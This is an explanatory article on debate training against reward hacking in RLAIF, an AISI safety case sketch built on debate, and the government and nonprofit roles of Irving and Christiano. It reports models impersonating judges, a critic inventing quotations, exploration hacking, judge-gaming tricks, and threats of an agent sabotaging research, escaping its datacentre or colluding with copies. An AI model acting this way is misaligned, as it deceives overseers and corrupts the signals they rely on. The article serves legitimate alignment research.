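MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

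Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct. At first the judge accepts 70 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.73. Later, Alice has learned to sound more convincing but is no better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, while the MCC falls to 0.34. The researchers measured reward hacking by the fall in MCC during training.

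### A slightly higher peak and a steadier result

Without Bob, the MCC fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then declined, much as in the experiments on overoptimization of reward models. With Bob, the MCC held up for much longer and her accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF without a critic | 72.63% |
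| Debate | 74.74% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.30% |

Using a judge instead of the known answers cost 4.67 percentage points at the peak, and debate won back 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's summary, and it amounts to about two more correct answers per hundred problems. The percentage is less certain than it looks because the gap is small and the figure for verifiable rewards comes from a single run. If the peak for verifiable rewards were really 75.85 percent, the lower end of its confidence interval, the same improvement would close about two-thirds of the gap.

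The researchers thought steady accuracy mattered more than peak accuracy. They knew when accuracy had peaked only because they had the answers. A developer training a model to do open-ended research would see the reward going up and have no signal to stop. In the baseline, they would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model, whereas with debate it would matter much less when they stopped.

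Alice learned more slowly in the debates, which complicates the interpretation of these results. The researchers had reduced the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained her solutions. Slower learning could by itself postpone reward hacking. It is a less natural explanation for the higher peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too. The researchers also compared players from different stages of training and found that both seemed to have stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through, with no obvious cycling between strategies.

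Alice's solutions are some of the best evidence that Bob made a difference. In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice did not insert these comments late in training, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

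Two simpler remedies failed. Reward hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic also did no better than the baseline, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also cites an experiment that used best-of-n sampling as a stand-in for training. In that experiment, adding a critic helped, but optimizing it added little. It is therefore unsettled how much Bob's own training contributes.

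In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice followed the instruction at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training soon overrode it, whether or not Bob took part. The researchers considered this a mild test, since prompted behavior is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training. A model that was already misaligned might also cooperate with its copy to deceive the judge. The DeepMind team hopes to avoid this by starting debate training before a model has any such tendency.

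### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and because the judge was biased toward long critiques, Bob soon won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on whether she is right, so training can't improve her accuracy.

The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that increased the further a critique went over the limit. Bob's private reasoning had no limit. Alice's peak accuracy was similar at all three lengths, although with 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. He has a natural advantage because he can tailor his critique to a solution he has already seen, while Alice has to write a solution that will hold up against any critique he comes up with.

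A short critique is enough to point out a wrong sign in the fourth line, but it may not be enough to explain a subtle error to a judge who knows less mathematics than Bob does. The length limit cuts explanation along with bluster, and the judge may most need help with the errors that take longest to explain. The researchers now think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them, and they would like to find restrictions with fewer drawbacks.

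The researchers called Bob an "Honest Broker" in his instructions and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but he lost reward whenever the judge accepted Alice's answer. By the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob instructed to make the strongest case against her. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice really had skipped, and others quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

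The DeepMind team does not consider Bob's dishonesty a failure in itself. It compares him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's lies matter only if they make her answers worse. This aim is weaker than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that both agents would end up telling the truth.

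A further experiment suggests that the truth had little advantage with this judge. The researchers used the known answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not that favoured Alice. He improved only slowly. When they rewarded him just for identifying correct solutions, he learned to do so reasonably well, so he could recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

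### Training in which the critic fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also with a solver, a critic and a weaker judge working on mathematics. During training, their solver became more accurate but their judge became less accurate. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic spoke last, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its final turn.

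A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as correct answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose the judge comes to accept only 30 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. A correct solution is still six times as likely to be rewarded, so training becomes less efficient but still favors correct solutions. If the critic improved until the judge rejected everything, that difference would disappear, as seems to have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

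*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different results mainly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and before training their model could already solve most of them and judge solutions to them. The DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which handicapped it artificially. DeepMind's model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising, so it could gain reward by getting better at either.

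The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference, but DeepMind's critic overwhelmed the judge on the harder problems too until the researchers limited how many words it could use. The word limit could therefore explain as much of the difference as the problems do, and nobody has varied the two separately. Across the experiments, a critic rewarded only for rejections learns to get them by whatever means the judge allows.

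Training can also fail to produce a meaningful debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models of 1 billion parameters each on prover-estimator debate, the 2025 rules under which Bob gives probabilities instead of looking for the mistake. They updated Bob five times as often as Alice, following the theorists' advice that Alice should always face a strong opponent. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimates or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and not just to the models' size. But before training, their Bob sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence of how capable models would behave under the same rules.

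### From mathematics to questions without known answers

Debate training is meant for tasks that have no answer key, since a developer who has one can use verifiable rewards instead. DeepMind imitated such a task by hiding the answers from the training process, but could still use them to measure accuracy. Elasky and colleagues chose programming problems and visual puzzles for the same reason. They hypothesized that their findings carry over to tasks such as creative writing or designing experiments, but did not test this.

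Researchers can therefore use mathematics to test whether an opponent keeps a model from drifting into persuasion under heavy training, and in DeepMind's experiment the opponent did. Mathematics is a favourable setting, though, because when Bob says that a step is false, the judge can often check by calculation. A judge can't calculate whether a research plan is promising, so a fluent but empty critique of a plan may be much harder to tell from a sound one.

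In another respect, DeepMind made the judge's job harder than necessary by asking whether Alice's final answer was correct rather than whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob exposed a false step, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem again to find out. In the theory of debate, however, finding one false step is enough to decide the debate.

When DeepMind trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems, her mathematics on new problems got much worse under verifiable rewards, but her ability to win over a judge declined much less. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. This is worrying because training on a few tasks where a model can fool its judge might affect its behaviour on many others.

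For tasks with no correct answer to check against, the DeepMind team suggests training with small models and checking the results with a more powerful judge that took no part in the training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used this kind of check, though without debate. When models trained against a small judge, Qwen3-4B, their rewards rose quickly, but their scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, showed only limited improvement, which revealed that the small judge's rewards overstated their progress.

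Training the small judge to imitate the larger one's verdicts made it work much better, but the models then learned subtler tricks. One was to restate the user's request with extra requirements that their own answer met, which could make a competing answer look incomplete. Models trained this way scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that relies on AI judges. A stronger judge can therefore reveal some of a model's reward hacking, but the same tricks may mislead both judges.

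## The authors in government and the safety case built on debate

Irving and Christiano took government jobs in 2024, before most of these training experiments. Christiano's job was to test the newest AI models. Irving at first worked mainly on how developers could show that their systems were safe, and he also advised officials. Neither was hired to develop RLHF or debate, but the British government's institute began researching debate anyway.

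### Two appointments

In December 2023, Irving agreed to leave Google DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, for the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, announced him as a research director on 5 February 2024 in the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, which describes him as "best known for debate". Irving started in April.

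The institute had recruited 23 technical researchers by February and had begun testing companies' models before release. Its tests were to cover whether models made chemical, biological or cyber attacks easier, how the models affected people and society, whether they could deceive people or copy themselves, and how well their safeguards worked.

On 16 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as NIST reported in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. According to his NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on how to run such tests and reduce the risks. The page credits him with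 pioneering RLHF but lists no work on it among his duties. He had already started a project, now part of the nonprofit METR, to evaluate companies' models from outside.

### Why Irving went, and what he later took back

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for moving. First, he thought safety research was too slow. Every existing method still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He was hopeful that many methods would work given enough time, and thought governments could help provide that time by getting companies to coordinate. Second, he thought he would have more influence at AISI than at a company, because so few senior technical people worked close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed.

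Irving also had a more personal reason, which bears on the dispute over RLHF. Safety work at an AI company improves safety, but it also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

At first he spent about 80 percent of his time on safety cases and the rest on general advice on anything from statistics to how soon powerful AI might arrive. By the end the proportions had reversed. In his first few days he helped word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea. He later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. AISI could present the findings of independent groups such as METR together with its own, and foreign officials took them more seriously than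 if those groups had presented them alone.

When he left DeepMind, Irving thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computers. "This was a bad take!" he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* in 2026. Some experiments do need a company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale, but he had come to think safety teams at companies explored only a narrow range of strategies, partly out of groupthink. Prover-estimator debate, which he helped develop at AISI, supports his revised view, because it consists of a set of rules and a proof, and neither required access to a frontier model.

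### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries used them long before anyone wrote one for AI. A developer can argue that a weak model can't do serious harm, and that safeguards would stop a stronger one. If a model could get past the safeguards, the developer has to argue that it won't try to.

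AISI researchers had already sketched arguments of the first two kinds. In May 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the first detailed sketch of the third kind. They set out the argument a developer could one day make and showed where it would need evidence, but left some of that evidence to be filled in.

They imagined a company that uses a somewhat superhuman system to do AI research. One copy, the oracle, discusses ideas with the staff. It can't run code, and the company logs its conversations. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The staff send it a question, and it runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger they considered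 is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data. The argument below covers only the agent. The oracle would need a separate argument, because it might persuade or blackmail the staff.

| Claim | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. | A proof that good players of realistic size exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent is not holding back |
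| 2. An agent that plays well is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as a complete examination, and trials of how well people judge |
| 3. In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε. | Evidence that the company retrains the agent often enough and updates every copy |
| 4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot do unacceptable harm. | Expert analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation of how many harmful actions the agent could take |

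Claims 1 and 2 together imply that the error rate is low at the end of training. Claim 3 extends this to deployment, and claim 4 is that an error rate this low is tolerable. Claim 1 gives little assurance without claim 2, because an agent that has mastered a badly designed game will be good at winning with wrong answers.

### Whether the agent has really learned to play

Playing well here means being close to an equilibrium. The theory doesn't show that training will reach one, and Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence that it would. A fast method can compute the equilibrium of some games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. DeepMind later trained a critic that ended up attacking nearly every solution, which shows that training can settle on something other than honesty.

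They were most worried about exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. A model could hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it, and training would then never reinforce that argument. From outside, this would look like ordinary training that had levelled off.

The developer would therefore need an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. One idea is to measure how much a trusted model gains from best-of-n sampling, which gives a minimum for what the agent should have discovered in training. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice was already playing about as well as possible, Bob shouldn't be able to reduce her reward by much. But Bob comes from the same model and might also be holding back.

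Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a reliable guarantee and called this "a major gap". Even their view that exploration hacking is the main way the first claim could fail was "mostly a hunch", so they left the evidence box for it blank.

### Whether winning means being right

People can't check a superhuman system's answers directly, so the second claim relies on a hypothetical procedure called M. M is the full examination for which debate is a shortcut, with a judge deciding at the end of every branch of the argument, and it is too large to run in practice. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

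Obfuscated arguments threaten the first of these steps. M would find the faulty step because it examines every step of such an argument, while debaters might never find it. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with this.

M itself could also be wrong. An experienced researcher may know that a project is promising without being able to explain why step by step, and AI research probably depends on a lot of knowledge like this. A debater might also change the meaning of a word between branches, since no judge sees both. Cross-examination was meant to catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

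The human judgements at the ends of the branches also have to be good. Training should average out random mistakes, but not biases that the judges share. A developer could hold trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, though people might judge worse on questions without known answers. The judge in training would also be a model that imitates people, and it might misrepresent their judgements, perhaps by colluding with the agent. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They hoped that people would be less biased about AI research than about moral or emotional questions. Irving later remarked that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which suggests that this hope needs testing.

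Finally, training only gets close to an equilibrium, so the agent's probabilities will be slightly off. The safety case therefore needs the theory's stability assumption, that such small errors don't change M's answers. The team wasn't sure how to support this assumption and left its box blank as well. If it fails, the system should become less useful, not more dangerous.

### Whether a few errors are tolerable

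An agent may behave differently once it is in use, so the sketch proposes continuing to debate all of its actions and retraining it at regular intervals. The idea comes from Christiano, who in 2021 described "low-stakes" settings, where a small number of decisions can't do much damage.

Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between retrainings, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss should then be at most about

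ρk√T + ρε′T

multiplied by some constant. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first part shrinks as the agent goes on learning, but the second stays the same, because it comes from errors that remain even when the agent plays well. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be enormous and the formula would offer no comfort.

Nobody would know which errors remain, so Buhl and colleagues assumed the worst, that the agent is plotting against the company and errs exactly where the judge can't see it. The safety case then depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage the research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and its error rate is at most 1 percent, which allows about ten bad actions. If faking the research convincingly takes 50, the agent can't do it, but if it takes five, the safety case fails.

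A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the finished paper several times, and the staff use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake each time.

The calculation also assumes that errors can't build up from one run to the next, which is why the staff reset the datacentre. The agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The agent could also mislead people slowly, through papers that contain no false statements but leave a wrong impression. The team named two other threats, malicious code hidden in the agent's output and escape from the datacentre, but did not work through them.

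Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was "not strong with current techniques". It also does not cover high-stakes uses, where the third and fourth claims fail. They hoped the argument could still help with an early system, kept under careful conditions, that does the research needed to make later systems safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this whole line of work for using the term "safety case" while departing from established practice. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used one to justify a system after building it. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which is mainly about how to train the system and extends through its use. But the sketch is far from a full study of hazards, because it examines one threat in detail and only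 names two others.

### Paying other people to fill the gaps

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described UK AISI's alignment team as a new group that would both write safety cases and fund alignment work. The team stated in its May 2025 agenda that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". It planned to break alignment proposals into safety case sketches, identify the missing pieces, and turn them into problems that specialists in other fields could solve without understanding the whole argument.

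The team started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide what its supervisors most need to know, and because an honest one could help with further research without sabotaging it. The team wanted proofs that a training method will produce an honest system if it has enough data, time and computing power, along with experiments to check whether the assumptions hold. One proposed experiment was to build a set of questions to test whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice when AI systems debate. In another, one group would train a model to have bad goals, and a second group would apply an alignment method without knowing what the first had done, to see how much of the bad behaviour survives.

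One reader commented that he didn't expect debate to work, but was glad it led to smaller problems worth solving for other reasons. A team member agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate. Exploration hacking, for example, could undermine any method that trains a capable model by reward.

The money came through the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). It offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, as well as computing power and advice from AISI's scientists. Irving told UKTN at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough". According to the UK government, by February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight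 countries. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

The fund covers debate and also AI control, which means preventing harm from systems that may be trying to cause it. Many of the alignment questions on the fund's first list concern debate and scalable oversight, but UK AISI explained that this reflected what its staff had worked on, not a ranking of importance. The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites researchers to look for impossibility results as well as guarantees, so a proof that some form of debate can't work would count as a success.

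### Irving's new organisation

Irving left AISI in 2026 because his family wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He founded a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon became Resolution, with colleagues from the alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to have AI systems do much of the research. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted it up to $160 million, several times the size of the Alignment Project. According to Resolution, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs.

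Debate is one of several approaches there. The founders wrote that they knew of no single approach that was very likely to succeed, and hoped that partial success in one area would fill a gap in another. For example, debate might have an equilibrium in which both sides are honest, but this is useless if training can't reach it. A better theory of learning could show whether it can. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could say so loudly if they found only obstacles.

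Their launch post has the heading "Alignment is not on track", though in the opening paragraph they write more cautiously that it is "unclear" whether alignment will be ready in time for superintelligence, which they think could arrive within a few years. Irving said on 80,000 Hours that he thought superintelligence was most likely two to three years away but could take ten. Asked when to slow down, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past.

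He told the podcast that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale, and that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He co-invented prover-estimator debate, and his assessment is close to what Barnes had written about that work a year earlier. He also said that current models can sustain an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays. Tests on them may therefore be weak evidence about debates between much stronger systems.

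Irving thought the companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but he didn't think anyone had a strong argument that it would. He traced part of the disagreement to discussions with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving was less confident of this, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. His team had trained it not to be racist when answering factual questions, but when they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Today's models generalise better, but Irving argued that all the evidence so far comes from systems that people can still supervise.

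### Christiano on OpenAI's board

Christiano stayed in government after the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he is now a senior technical adviser. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He attends meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer. To limit the conflict of interest, he takes no part in CAISI's work related to OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. Evaluating models had been the main duty in his 2024 job description.

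Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. One of his reasons was that companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can", which could lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was no longer only theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but warned that these were subjective guesses.

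By November, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Speaking as a private citizen, he called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Otherwise, an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety. He expected the security work to take months, possibly up to a year, and acknowledged that few people shared his view.
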